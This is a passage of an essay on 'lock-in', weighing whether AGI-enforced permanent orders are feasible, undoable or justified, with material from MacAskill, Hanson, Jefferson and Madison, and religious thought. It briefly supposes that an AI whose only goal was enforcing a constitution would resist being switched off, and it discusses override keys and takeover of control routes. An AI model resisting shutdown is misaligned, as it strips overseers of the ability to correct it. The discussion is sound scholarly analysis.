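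*AGI and Lock-in* has a subtler reply to anyone who expects the chance to fall. Many stable orders are possible now. If they all became permanently very unlikely, that would suggest society had already stabilised itself to some extent, at least against those orders. This is true, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. A world that had permanently ruled out dictatorship and left everything else open would count as partly stabilised, but it would hardly alarm anyone who fears lock-in.

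The calculation also assumes that a locked-in order never ends. Suppose instead that each fixed order has a 0.01% chance of collapsing in any year, so that it lasts 10,000 years on average, and that an open society still has a 0.1% chance a year of producing a new one. In the long run, people would live under some fixed order 91% of the time, but it would be a series of different orders. Many of the people living under them would be worse off for it, and no founder would achieve the permanent order he wanted.

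### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a ruler could reach permanent control without having the means for it at the start. The leaders of a new world government might make themselves very likely to stay in power for ten years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The scope of lock-in could also grow. A group might first secure only its own position and later lock in particular laws, or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that gradually led to stricter ones.

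Each period is twice as long as the last, so the leaders would need to survive 17 of them to pass a million years. If they had a 90% chance of surviving each period, their chance of surviving all 17 would be about 17%. With a 99% chance each time, it would be 84%. To have a good chance of lasting for ever, they would have to make each period safer than the one before, despite its greater length. If the risk of losing power were 10% in the first ten years and halved in every period after that, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing it. This would require their risk per year to fall by roughly three-quarters from one period to the next.

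*AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons why rulers might want to introduce stability gradually. They would not have to commit all the resources at once or wait for all the technology. They could start before they knew what they wanted to preserve, and become surer of their values over hundreds of years. AGI might also speed up wars and shifts of power so much that biological rulers had to make society more stable just to live out their natural lifespans. Once the basic machinery was in place, keeping society stable for much longer might take few extra resources. MacAskill makes a similar point about surveillance, which could help a government both stop people from making biological weapons and stay in power.

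He thinks it is probably already possible to start such a sequence, because AGI may arrive within years or decades. He thinks the American founders may even have done so. Their liberal values have survived in modified form for about 250 years. If the United States were first to build superintelligence, and AI-enforced institutions then adopted those values, the founders would have shaped the very distant future in a direction they preferred. But this would have taken a great deal of luck, including a favourable outcome in the Civil War and a technology they could not have imagined.

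Many things could interrupt the sequence. A rival power might catch up during the first ten years, or the leaders might quarrel. A ruler might give up power voluntarily or reconsider his values, though MacAskill thinks dictators are less likely to reflect seriously because they never have to hear opposing views. Rules that make emergency powers expire might also help, if anyone could still enforce them.

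Rulers can also misjudge their position. In 1975 Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in India and jailed many of her opponents, and parliament later postponed the election due in 1976. She then called one for March 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. MacAskill thinks advanced AI would make such mistakes much rarer because it would be better at predicting events. That would help a ruler most if opponents did not have equally good advice.

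This argument works only if a ruler's chance of losing power falls quickly, whereas the argument from enough time works only if an open society's chance of being locked in stays fairly high. But an open society could also use ten safe years to make the next twenty safer, and nothing in the mathematics favours the ruler. If he has an advantage, it is that openness has to survive every attempt to end it, as Karnofsky pointed out.

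### Is society unusually easy to shape now?

*What We Owe the Future* compares present society to molten glass, which can still take many shapes but may soon harden. It gives the example of ancient China, where rival philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought and the culture could have developed in many directions. By the Song dynasty, Chinese culture had become much harder to change. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools.

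Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill's book offers no way to measure how easily a society can change. The book also describes the modern world as having a single global culture, which does not suggest an age of great variety. The Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, so Chinese thought may have been so varied because there was no empire rather than because Chinese civilisation was young. Schliesser thinks MacAskill should have paid more attention to institutions that prevent empire and preserve diversity. He also doubts that technology naturally makes values more uniform. Writing, for example, greatly increased the variety of ideas people could express and pass on.

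These are good criticisms of "early plasticity, later rigidity" as a general law of history, and later Chinese history supports them. After defeats by foreign powers, the government abolished the Confucian civil service examinations in 1905, and the monarchy fell a few years later. A supposedly rigid culture became easier to change when rivals arrived, much as Hanson would predict. But the argument for escape velocity requires only that future rulers will have tools for keeping power that earlier ones lacked, not that today's world is unusually easy to shape.

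Schliesser also attacks the premise, which he quotes from *AGI and Lock-in*, that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers might agree to set up a lasting institution. He considers this a utopian hope for world peace. Such an agreement is hard to imagine at present, but one country could become dominant without it, and defence-dominance could preserve a divided world without it too.

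### What the estimates mean

Finnveden and his co-authors think their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that a trillion-year stable society is feasible, and their own best guess is more than one half. For both figures, they assume that AGI is available and leave aside interference by aliens. The figures concern feasibility, so someone could accept them and still think it very unlikely that anyone will build such a society.

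MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. That estimate is consistent with two very different centuries. Suppose the far future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. There could be a one-in-three chance that events this century settle which it will be, and a two-in-three chance that they change nothing. Or this century could be certain to settle it partly, so that by 2100 a well-informed observer would give one of the outcomes a 79% chance instead of 50%.

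He expects most of the fall to come from things other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. The estimate is an average that includes the possibility that none of the events he describes will happen, and he says he is not confident that they will. It rests on his judgements that AGI will probably arrive this century, that explosive technological and industrial growth is more likely than not to follow, and that some people will try to use the resulting power to control the future. He does not derive the last of these from a model. Someone who shared Hanson's doubts about a rapid takeover would probably give a smaller estimate, unless they thought the first settlement of space would determine nearly as much.

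## Whether a fixed order can be undone

If people came to regret an order that was meant to last forever, their ability to undo it would depend on four things: whether change was physically possible, whether anyone had the authority to make it, whether anyone able to make it wanted to, and whether they could recover what the order had destroyed.

An unamendable clause depends on its authority, which is often weak, since anyone can print a new text. When enough powerful people want a change, they can usually find a judge or an assembly to approve it, as the ruling party did in Honduras. It is harder to recover what people lost while the old rule was in force. Stephen Girard's school could admit black boys from 1968, but it could not go back and teach the ones it had turned away over the previous 120 years.

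Under an AI-enforced constitution, people who wanted a change might be unable to make it. The AI would carry out any change that followed an amendment procedure in the text. Without such a procedure, opponents would have to defeat loyal machines that outnumbered them, and the founders might be among those opponents. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that almost nobody may be willing to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. However, a single powerful group that was willing might be enough to establish one.

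Residents of a community that a controller resets could elect a new ruler under their own laws, but the controller would return them to a time before the election. The controller, by contrast, could end the resets at any moment by turning off a program. Someone could also recover the lost histories, unless the controller had deleted them. In the earlier example, the controller discarded four centuries for every one it kept. If it stored the last state of each discarded run, somebody could later restart all four communities. There might then be five versions of the same people, with different memories and perhaps different religions.

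### Open in law, closed in practice

A stranger case would be a country of 10 million simulated people whose makers designed them to approve of their ruler. A simple majority could change any law, elections would be fair, and the police would leave critics alone. The citizens could vote the ruler out every year, but they never would. A foreign observer who checked only the laws and the ballots would report a healthy democracy.

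The citizens have every legal power they need, but anyone who knew how their makers had designed them could predict how they would vote.

Entrenchment would make a designer's job easier, because the designer would have to shape the values of only enough people to block an amendment. If an amendment needs two-thirds of a 300-seat assembly, 101 members who cannot want it are enough to block it, whatever the other 199 and the public think.

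If the design worked, the only people likely to reverse it would be outsiders or stored earlier versions of the citizens. Either group would have to edit the citizens' minds or take power from them, despite the citizens' sincere objections. Founders who want to keep the order reversible therefore have to consider what later people will want as well as what the law will allow them to do.

### Expiry dates and scheduled conventions

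One way to keep an order open to change is to have it expire unless somebody renews it. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. He took the figure from mortality tables, which showed that about half of the adults alive at any time would die within that period. By coincidence, 19 years is also the median lifespan of national constitutions.

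In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse after, say, 20 years unless reauthorised. He thinks this is especially attractive where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems or the use of resources in space. His example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating definitive ones five years later, which came into force four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

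Intelsat was an easy test, since it had no army and its members could refuse to renew. An expiry date is useless if the people who decide on renewal are not free to refuse. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament for four years. By 1937 the other parties were gone, and parliament renewed the act that year and again in 1939. In 1943 Hitler extended it himself by decree.

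If simulated people ran a thousand times faster than biological people, they would experience a 20-year law as lasting 20,000 years. MacAskill suggests that such a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead. Whoever measured the computation could then delay the expiry by under-reporting the total, or bring it forward by running pointless programs.

An expiry date also leaves open who governs after it passes. Machines that had followed the old constitution would need instructions for what to do then, and anyone those instructions favoured would have a reason to block renewal.

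Scheduled conventions avoid this gap, because the old constitution stays in force until people agree on a new one. Fourteen American states ask their voters at fixed intervals, often every 20 years, whether to hold a convention on the state constitution. The last convention to result from one of these votes was Rhode Island's in 1986. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote at least every 20 years, but the legislature has not held one since 1970, and nobody has made it do so. Legislators have little reason to want a convention that might reduce their powers.

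### Keyholders and outsiders

An emergency override would let certain people suspend an AI-enforced constitution. The AI would have to treat the override as part of the constitution, because a system whose only goal was enforcement would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

The founders would also have to decide who held the keys. Suppose there are nine keyholders, and any five can trigger the override. A usurper who wants to abolish the constitution has to win over five of them, and so does a regime that wants to block the override permanently. If the founders fear usurpers more and require seven keys, the regime needs to win over only three. In general, with *n* keyholders and *k* keys required, misuse takes *k* people and obstruction takes *n* − *k* + 1, so the two numbers add up to *n* + 1. Adding keyholders can make both harder, but keyholders die or resign, and whoever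 chose their replacements could gradually gain control of the override.

Founders could also leave some communities outside the order to preserve alternatives. Sri Lanka's Buddhists needed such a community in the eighteenth century. They still had their scriptures, but only fully ordained monks could ordain new ones, and the island no longer had enough of them. In 1753 monks from Siam, whose own tradition came partly from Sri Lanka, travelled to Kandy and restarted the ordinations.

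Communities of this kind help mainly with recovery, since their members still know how to live differently. They don't give anyone the power to change the dominant order, and a dominant institution could easily disable them. It could isolate them, or regulate their schools until their children agreed with the majority. The Amish, for example, rely on American courts to protect their separate schooling. A community strong enough to resist would be a rival, and founders who wanted uncontested power would be unlikely to leave one in place.

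### One approved route

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more ambitious design, an institution that could be changed only by a few approved means, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It says this could plausibly be good, though building it might require some of the same methods as fixing particular values. For example, an AI system could protect elections from coups, fraud and foreign interference, then enforce whatever the voters decided.

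If a fixed order could be changed by only one route, capturing that route would become much more valuable. If the route were voting, a candidate who could mass-produce voters would win everything, and the machines would then defend her victory against everybody else. If it were moral reflection, people would try to capture whoever decided which arguments counted as reflection and which as manipulation. Founders could try to prevent this by fixing the definitions of a voter and a fair argument, but they would then be deciding questions they had wanted to leave open, such as whether simulated people may vote.

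They would also have to decide what the machines should do if voters chose to abolish voting. If the machines carried out that decision, a single bad election could end the order, but if they blocked it, elections would be permanent even if no one wanted them. The German Basic Law takes the second approach by barring parliament from abolishing democracy through a constitutional amendment.

### The long reflection

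Some philosophers want humanity to keep its options open while it works out what it values. Ord's *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security*, divides the future into three phases. In the first, people reach existential security by reducing the risk of extinction or permanent collapse and keeping it low. In the second, the long reflection, they work out what they want before taking any step that could settle much of the future, such as letting people adopt radically new biological forms. In the third, they act on their conclusions.

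*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill describes the idea. In one, he imagines 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. In another, he suggests it might take a million years. He compares it to a person thinking before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is the same share of its future as seven hours of an 80-year life.

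MacAskill's main reason for waiting is that intelligent and morally serious people have been confident and badly wrong, as Aristotle was about slavery. He wants people to commit in advance only to things that almost any moral view would welcome, such as more knowledge and more empathy. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would judge those arguments, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

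The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that people mainly need more time. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that they are also bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, care a great deal about status and are easy to manipulate. He hopes that people's slow and rather mysterious progress on these flaws will continue if nobody gains the power to permanently disrupt it.

Ord replied that he supports both ideas as parts of the same process. He sees the long reflection as a continuation of the messy way philosophy, politics and religion have improved morality so far, and he is wary of formalising it in case it gets stuck. Wei Dai still disagrees with Ord's book about the order of events. He doesn't think humanity can be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because people with these flaws might take a wrong turn early on, or stop too soon out of overconfidence.

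### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader concept, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a halfway stage at which society is heading towards one of the best futures it could have, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The long reflection is one proposal for what this stage might look like. MacAskill compares people at this stage to travellers lost in the wilderness who climb to higher ground before choosing a direction. He rejects designing an ideal society now, because most past utopias look terrible to later generations. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problem at each moment, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, would give too little guidance when superintelligence raised many huge problems at once.

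His provisional list of what viatopia needs includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, debates in which better arguments win over time, and a wide range of possible futures. It also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Viatopia would therefore be a partly fixed order itself, and its founders would need safeguards that can fail or be taken over by people who would misuse them. The definition depends on where a society is heading, so two people with opposed values could both support viatopia and disagree about whether any actual society was one.

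MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests reaching viatopia in small steps. The country that leads in AI might pause its most advanced work for one month, then extend the pause if its leaders decide they need longer. Or it might invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with AGI. They could adopt one for a year, then negotiate again. This is a hopeful version of the way a ruler might use ten safe years to secure another 20.

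One commenter objected that a series of ever longer constitutions, first for a month and then for a year, would gradually slide into lock-in. He also noted that a ruler who keeps extending his power wants the same thing throughout, whereas people who reflect may change their minds, so it is less clear why one pause should lead to a longer one. The first objection is strongest if renewal becomes routine. If the delegates could really refuse each time, a long series of short constitutions would still be fairly easy to stop.

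### Who governs while everyone reflects?

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that the need to keep the peace during a long reflection undermines the plan. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or a single country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is the sort of question people would want to reflect on first. So is whether to greatly extend lifespans, which might persuade people to wait for the results. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related objection that safety and reflection can't be separate stages, because making the world safer often means giving up moral options.

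Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, adds that within a few decades, small, ordinary choices often add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. Ord guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be safer than a single world state.

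Much of this disagreement is about what the rules would have to prevent. If they had to stop every change that is irreversible in practice, Hanson would be right, since even languages and family customs change that way. Rules that covered only a short list, such as permanent claims to other star systems and the design of minds that cannot change their views, would need much less power behind them, though somebody would still have to write the list and enforce it.

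The rules of the discussion would also influence its conclusions. A commenter on Wei Dai's post points out that everything people learn affects how they understand what they learn next, so slightly different versions of the same process could end in violent disagreement. Stocker suspects that the philosophers might defend whatever society supported them, as Aristotle did.

Hanson also fears that people would get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if 20 blocs all had to agree and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, a proposal to end it would pass only about 12% of the time. If the reflection instead expired on a set date unless the same consensus renewed it, a small group could end it too early.

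Delay also gives others a chance to act first. Stocker argues that if the first group to settle the galaxy gained enough by it, some group would break the agreement to wait. If everyone expected this, waiting would be worth less to each group, and breaking the agreement would become even more tempting.

*How to Make the Future Better* describes a similar problem between the United States and China, each of which might race ahead in AI if the other slowed down. MacAskill sees some hope because neither government would want an economy that doubled every six months, and each would probably discover cheating in time to respond. These conditions might keep two governments to an agreement for some years, but they seem much less likely to stop every group capable of leaving for space from doing so for 10,000 years.

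### When is it better to wait?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the risk of pre-emption matters. Suppose a group would choose the right order 70% of the time if it decided now, and 90% of the time if it decided later. The right order is worth 1, and error and pre-emption are both worth 0. If the chance of pre-emption is *p*, deciding now is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.9(1 − *p*). Waiting is better if *p* is below 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 22%.

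If the risk is the same every year, a group that waits ten years can accept a risk of about 2.5% a year, but a group that waits 10,000 years can accept only about 0.0025% a year, or 1 in 40,000.

This risk also comes from sources other than rivals. The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, thinks that most of the suffering we should expect in the future would come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, not from the considered choices of careful people. The 90% figure applies only if careful people are still in control when the decision is made, so *p* has to include every way they might lose control.

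Waiting can become more attractive when a wrong order would be disastrous. Suppose a wrong order is worth −1 and pre-emption is still worth nothing. Deciding now is then worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.8(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of pre-emption, so waiting is better as long as that chance is below 50%. If a wrong order is worth −2, waiting is better up to a chance of about 86%.

However, whoever acts first might also impose a disastrous order. If pre-emption is as bad as the group's own mistake, the limit returns to 22%, however terrible both are, because only the chance of ending up with the right order matters. If pre-emption is worth −1 and the group's own mistake is worth 0, the limit falls to about 10.5%. The possibility of disaster therefore raises the limit above 22% only for a group that thinks its own mistake would be worse than pre-emption.

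Many groups would think the opposite about their rivals. A group that was 95% sure of its present judgement would also see no point in waiting for one that was right 90% of the time. The most confident groups would therefore be the most likely to act first.

Temporary commitments offer a third option. Suppose that a group adopts a temporary order now, which prevents pre-emption and has an even chance of ending on its expiry date. If it ends, the later judgement replaces the earlier one, which otherwise stays in place. On the original assumption that error and pre-emption are worth nothing, the temporary order is worth 0.8, halfway between 0.7 for the earlier judgement and 0.9 for the later one. Waiting without any order is better only if the chance of pre-emption is below about 11%. But if the temporary order has only a 10% chance of ending on time, it is worth 0.72, barely more than a permanent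 one.

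## Whether it is right to bind later generations

These calculations measure success by whether the group gets the social order it would call right. They leave out the views of people born later, who would have to live under that order. Two of the American founders argued by letter about whether anyone may decide for later generations.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson's claim that every constitution lapses after 19 years concludes a longer argument in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), which he wrote in Paris while France was drafting a constitution. He thought he could prove that one generation has no right to bind another. His first premise was that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take its produce but not use it up. When a man dies, Jefferson argued, his land reverts to society, and his children may inherit it only because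 society has made a law allowing it. If he had a natural right to bind the land after his death, he could mortgage it for centuries, and it would then belong to the dead.

Jefferson's second premise was that a society has no rights beyond those of its members added together. If no individual can bind the people who come after him, a whole generation can't either. The law may require an heir to pay his father's debts because both live under the same society. No higher authority governs two generations in this way, so Jefferson compared them to two independent nations.

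To work out when a generation ends, Jefferson first imagined one whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Since real generations overlap, he instead used the time it would take for half of all living adults to die. He took a figure of 18 years and 8 months from a table by the naturalist Buffon, rounded it up to 19 years, and concluded that no debt could bind for longer. He argued that constitutions and laws must lapse at the same point, because government deals only with persons and property, and the living are masters of both.

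Jefferson anticipated the reply that people who can repeal a law are already free of it. He wrote that repeal would be as good as expiry only if majorities could always get their way, and that factions, bribery and unequal representation prevent this. He also thought later legislatures could reassign land that donors had given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls Jefferson's premise about the earth a cliché of the time.

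Jefferson's rule becomes ambiguous if people stop dying. It could mean that a constitution lapses when most of the people who adopted it are dead, or when newcomers outnumber those still alive. In a population of constant size, the two happen together. Among ageless people, the first might never happen, while the second could happen within decades. Jefferson's reason for the rule, that the living majority should govern, supports the second reading.

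### Madison's reply

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, with practical objections to an expiring constitution. If people remade their government so often, it would never gain the respect they give to old things, the revisions would create factions, and the country might have no government between one constitution and the next. He thought expiring laws would be worse, because most property rights depend on laws. As each deadline approached, property would lose value and people would fight over who should have it.

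He disagreed in principle about debts. He argued that the living have a natural right to the earth only in its unimproved state. If they benefit from improvements made by earlier people, they owe something in return, and they meet that obligation by carrying out the wishes those people attached to the improvements. A debt may, for example, have funded a war that saved later generations from conquest. In his view, fairness requires only that the burdens a generation passes on do not exceed the benefits.

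The founders of an AI-enforced order could make the same argument if that order brought their descendants peace and wealth. But unlike a loan, which a debtor can pay off, a duty to obey an unamendable creed would never end. Since peace is a continuing benefit, it may justify a continuing duty to keep whatever rules it depends on. It would not justify the founders' rules about worship or marriage unless peace depended on those too.

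Madison's last argument was about consent. Majority rule rests on an original agreement that must have been unanimous. If only express consent counted, everyone who came of age would have to join that agreement personally before a majority could bind them. Madison concluded that people tacitly assent to established laws when they do not object. His argument is a serious problem for Jefferson, because just before a constitution expired, nearly half the adults would be living under rules they had never voted on. *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner 2025) describes tacit assent as a device that lets founding principles persist while the people's will keeps changing.

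Silence is evidence of assent, however, only if objecting could achieve something. It would be very weak evidence in a country where loyal machines blocked every reform. Madison himself liked Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens, although he did not expect Congress to adopt it.

Jefferson never gave up the view that one generation should not bind the next. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval* (1816), he compared keeping an ancestor's institutions to making a man wear the coat that fitted him as a boy. He made one exception in *Thomas Jefferson to John Cartwright, 5 June 1824*, where he wrote that nothing is unchangeable except the inherent rights of man. But somebody has to decide what those rights are and who has them, and Jefferson, who kept slaves until he died, denied them in practice to the people he enslaved.

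### Would a freeze preserve mistakes?

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. The Romans, for example, were proud that, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice, but they crucified people and kept slaves. Almost every other society has had a moral blind spot on that scale, so it would be surprising if ours were an exception. Williams suspects that many of the wrongdoers sincerely believed they were doing right. Our parents did not get nearly everything right, as the parents of the first generation to get everything right probably would.

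His second argument does not depend on history. Suppose you are 95% sure that each of 15 practices, such as how we treat animals, prisoners or the distant poor, is not a moral catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that you are right about all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Without independence, the chance could range from 25%, if no two of the practices could both be catastrophes, to 95%, if a sound moral outlook would make you right about all of them together.

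If Williams is right, freezing values at almost any date would preserve at least one grave error. He recommends making laws easy to change, and criticises the Congress that wrote Prohibition into the US Constitution instead of just giving Congress the power to ban alcohol. Later members could see how the ban worked in practice, but needed a supermajority to end it.

But even if we are probably wrong about something, changing our view might not make us less wrong. Suppose that in each century an open society has a chance *a* of correcting its view on some question if that view is wrong, and a chance *b* of abandoning it if it is right. In the long run, the society will be right *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time. If *a* is ten times *b*, that is about 91%. Someone who is 95% sure of today's view would therefore do better to freeze it, unless *a* is more than 19 times *b*. Someone who is only 70%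 sure would do better to leave it open if *a* is more than about 2.3 times *b*.

The case against freezing values depends on how much we should trust our own confidence in them, and on whether they would later change for good reasons. The historical record gives us good reason to distrust that confidence, since slave owners were often confident too. It is weaker evidence about how values will change in the future. Change through conquest or fashion has no particular tendency to correct errors, and Williams fears that we do not yet have the kind of public debate in which good ideas reliably win.

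He also assumes that moral questions have right answers. A relativist can object that past societies look wrong only by our standards, and that people living under an order frozen in 1300 would see everything before 1300 as progress towards it. This goes too far in the case of slavery, because slaves objected at the time and their owners defended it partly with false claims about what slaves were like. Still, a consistent relativist cannot say that a freeze would preserve moral errors, only that it would impose the founders' values on people who might not share them. A believer in a final revelation may reply instead that if human moral judgement is so unreliable, people should hold on to the one teaching that did not come from humans.

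### Ulysses and his crew

Writers who defend constitutional limits often compare them to the ropes that tied Homer's Ulysses to the mast. Ulysses wanted to hear the sirens without swimming to his death, so he had his crew tie him up and told them to ignore his pleas. Binding oneself in this way is called precommitment. On this view, a constitution protects a society against its own panics and temptations. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes Spinoza's use of the story, in which judges who refuse a king's unlawful command are obeying his standing orders, as the crew obeyed Ulysses.

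Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework that people ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over us. His answer, as Kis (2009) summarises it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that people cannot decide anything together until they have agreed how to decide, and they would never finish if every dispute reopened that question. On this view, founders who make a procedure hard to change help later generations to govern themselves.

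In *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses. According to Kis, he argues that settling on a procedure is not precommitment, since it does not rule out any particular decision. Entrenching a right does rule out decisions, but the comparison still fails. Ulysses was one man who was lucid when he gave the order and expected to be out of his mind later. A society consists of many people who disagree in good faith, and the later majority may be as lucid as the earlier one, so there is no reason to treat the founders' majority as the society's real self. If the fear is of sudden panics, a delay before laws take effect would deal with them. Ulysses' crew also had precise instructions, whereas judges have to interpret vague principles for themselves.

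Elster once found the comparison between a person binding himself and a society binding itself more persuasive. In *Ulysses Unbound* he credits his change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people try only to bind others. Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses not only had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

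Kis defends part of the idea. An elected parliament is also a small group that uses its own judgement and may disagree with most citizens, so Waldron's objections would also count against representative government, which Waldron supports. Kis argues that perfectly calm people could have good reason to bind themselves to whichever procedure is most likely to produce correct decisions, as long as they keep ultimate control over the officials they authorise.

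This may be enough to defend a constitutional court, but it would not justify an AI enforcer that nobody could overrule. Waldron's objection also becomes stronger with time. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast and, in Spinoza's telling, thanked his crew afterwards, but the founders of a thousand-year constitution would be long dead while it still bound other people. Ageless founders who bound only themselves would be closer to Ulysses, though only until they had children, who would be bound too.

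### Protecting later people from one another

Waldron objects to one majority binding another, but later generations also contain minorities. If a majority in the year 3000 wanted slaves, an entrenched ban would frustrate that majority and protect the people it meant to enslave. Both groups belong to a later generation, so describing the ban simply as the dead ruling the living would be misleading. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that permanently enshrining some basic human rights might be good. It adds that many groups might agree never to allow certain catastrophes, such as the use of a weapon that could end civilisation.

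A short list of protections leaves less room for error than a complete moral code, but it can still go wrong. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, the US Supreme Court used a right meant to protect people from the government to protect slavery. It held that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories, partly because a ban would deprive slave owners of their property. Founders who wanted to make a right permanent would therefore also have to settle who counts as a person and what counts as property, or leave later generations free to correct both.

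The other argument for binding is that somebody worse might do it first. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes a passage in which MacAskill says that if lock-in will happen anyway, we should push for values that are open-minded and exploratory. He thinks it would be better still to rule out lock-in openly, so that nobody would have to race to do it first. The argument about rivals seems right, but it justifies only as much binding as it takes to stop the rival. If an enforceable treaty could prevent anyone from fixing the world's values, founders could not use the threat of a rival to justify making their own religion permanent.

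Ruling out lock-in would also impose a value, openness, on later people. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, accepts openness as the most prudent way to respect their autonomy, but notes that it is a controversial value that later generations may regret. Schliesser complains that MacAskill's movement presumes to legislate for humanity though nobody, living or future, has authorised it to. He thinks real respect for moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded people too.

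Jefferson's principle offers a partial answer. A generation that closed off the future would bind the next, so a rule against doing this would limit only what each generation may do to its successors. People could still choose a closed life, as the Amish do, provided their children could leave. However, somebody would have to enforce the rule on people who never agreed to it, so Schliesser's complaint about authority would remain.

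### If the doctrine is true

Many religious founders would say that this misses the main point. If their doctrine is true, if people who lose it lose eternal life, and if a fixed order would keep more people in the faith, then no worldly harm seems large enough to justify letting the doctrine lapse. Aquinas argued similarly that heretics could justly be put to death, because rulers executed forgers and corrupting the faith is much worse than corrupting money.

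The most direct religious objection to binding later generations is that God asks for faith freely given, which a fixed order could not produce. *Dignitatis Humanae*, the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom, teaches that the act of faith is by its nature free. The Quran says that there is no compulsion in religion, although classical Muslim jurists generally held that a man who left Islam should be put to death.

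John Locke argued in the 1680s that force is useless in religion because it cannot change what people believe. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied that force could make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Schooling and isolation also shape belief, and precise editing of minds might produce completely sincere conviction. Locke's argument would fail against future founders who used these methods. The argument from freedom would still apply, because if God wants people to turn to him freely, installing a sincere conviction in them does not achieve that.

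Not every believer accepts this account of faith. Calvinists hold that God gives faith to those he has chosen, who cannot finally resist it. But on that view no founder could guarantee faith with a machine, because it comes from God. Several traditions also teach that God will look after his own message. In the Book of Acts, the Pharisee Gamaliel advises the authorities in Jerusalem to leave the apostles alone, because a merely human movement will fail and nobody can stop one that comes from God. A founder might answer that God works through human effort. That is a good reason to teach and persuade people, but those methods leave them able to refuse.

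The rabbis of the Talmud discussed whether one generation may bind another. This was more than a thousand years before Jefferson, who believed that nobody had yet asked the question. In Deuteronomy, Moses makes the covenant both with the people standing before him and with those who are not there. According to one passage in the Talmud, God held Mount Sinai over the Israelites and threatened to bury them under it unless they accepted the Torah. A rabbi objected that this would give them an excuse for breaking it. Another, Rava, replied that the Jews had willingly accepted it again in the time of Esther. So Rava thought that a later generation's free acceptance mattered, even for a law that came from God.

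Liberal thinkers start from the fact that the people who enforce a doctrine can be wrong. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion assumes infallibility, by which he meant deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, however sure one is. The argument applies even to a believer who says he is only passing on the message of an infallible God, because he still relies on human judgement about which text is the revelation and how to read it. The Catholic Church's teaching on religious liberty shows how much such a reading can change in a century.

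Mill also argued that even a true creed becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody may dispute it, because people go on repeating the words without feeling what they mean. Some believers would still prefer a dead dogma to open unbelief. That preference is reasonable if outward observance has value by itself, but not if salvation requires living faith.

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes the freedom to change one's religion. Saudi Arabia objected to this clause and abstained in the final vote. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, defended the article by quoting the Quran's words that whoever wishes may believe and whoever wishes may disbelieve.

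A church can still declare its own doctrine unchangeable without wronging anyone, as long as members can leave. It is wrong to impose that doctrine on people who have no way out, and believers also have a practical reason to oppose doing so. Madison warned in 1785 that an authority able to establish Christianity could as easily establish one Christian sect and exclude the rest. If every group that was sure of its faith felt entitled to fix it for everyone, the most powerful group would impose its faith, whether or not it was true.

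### People who exist because of the order

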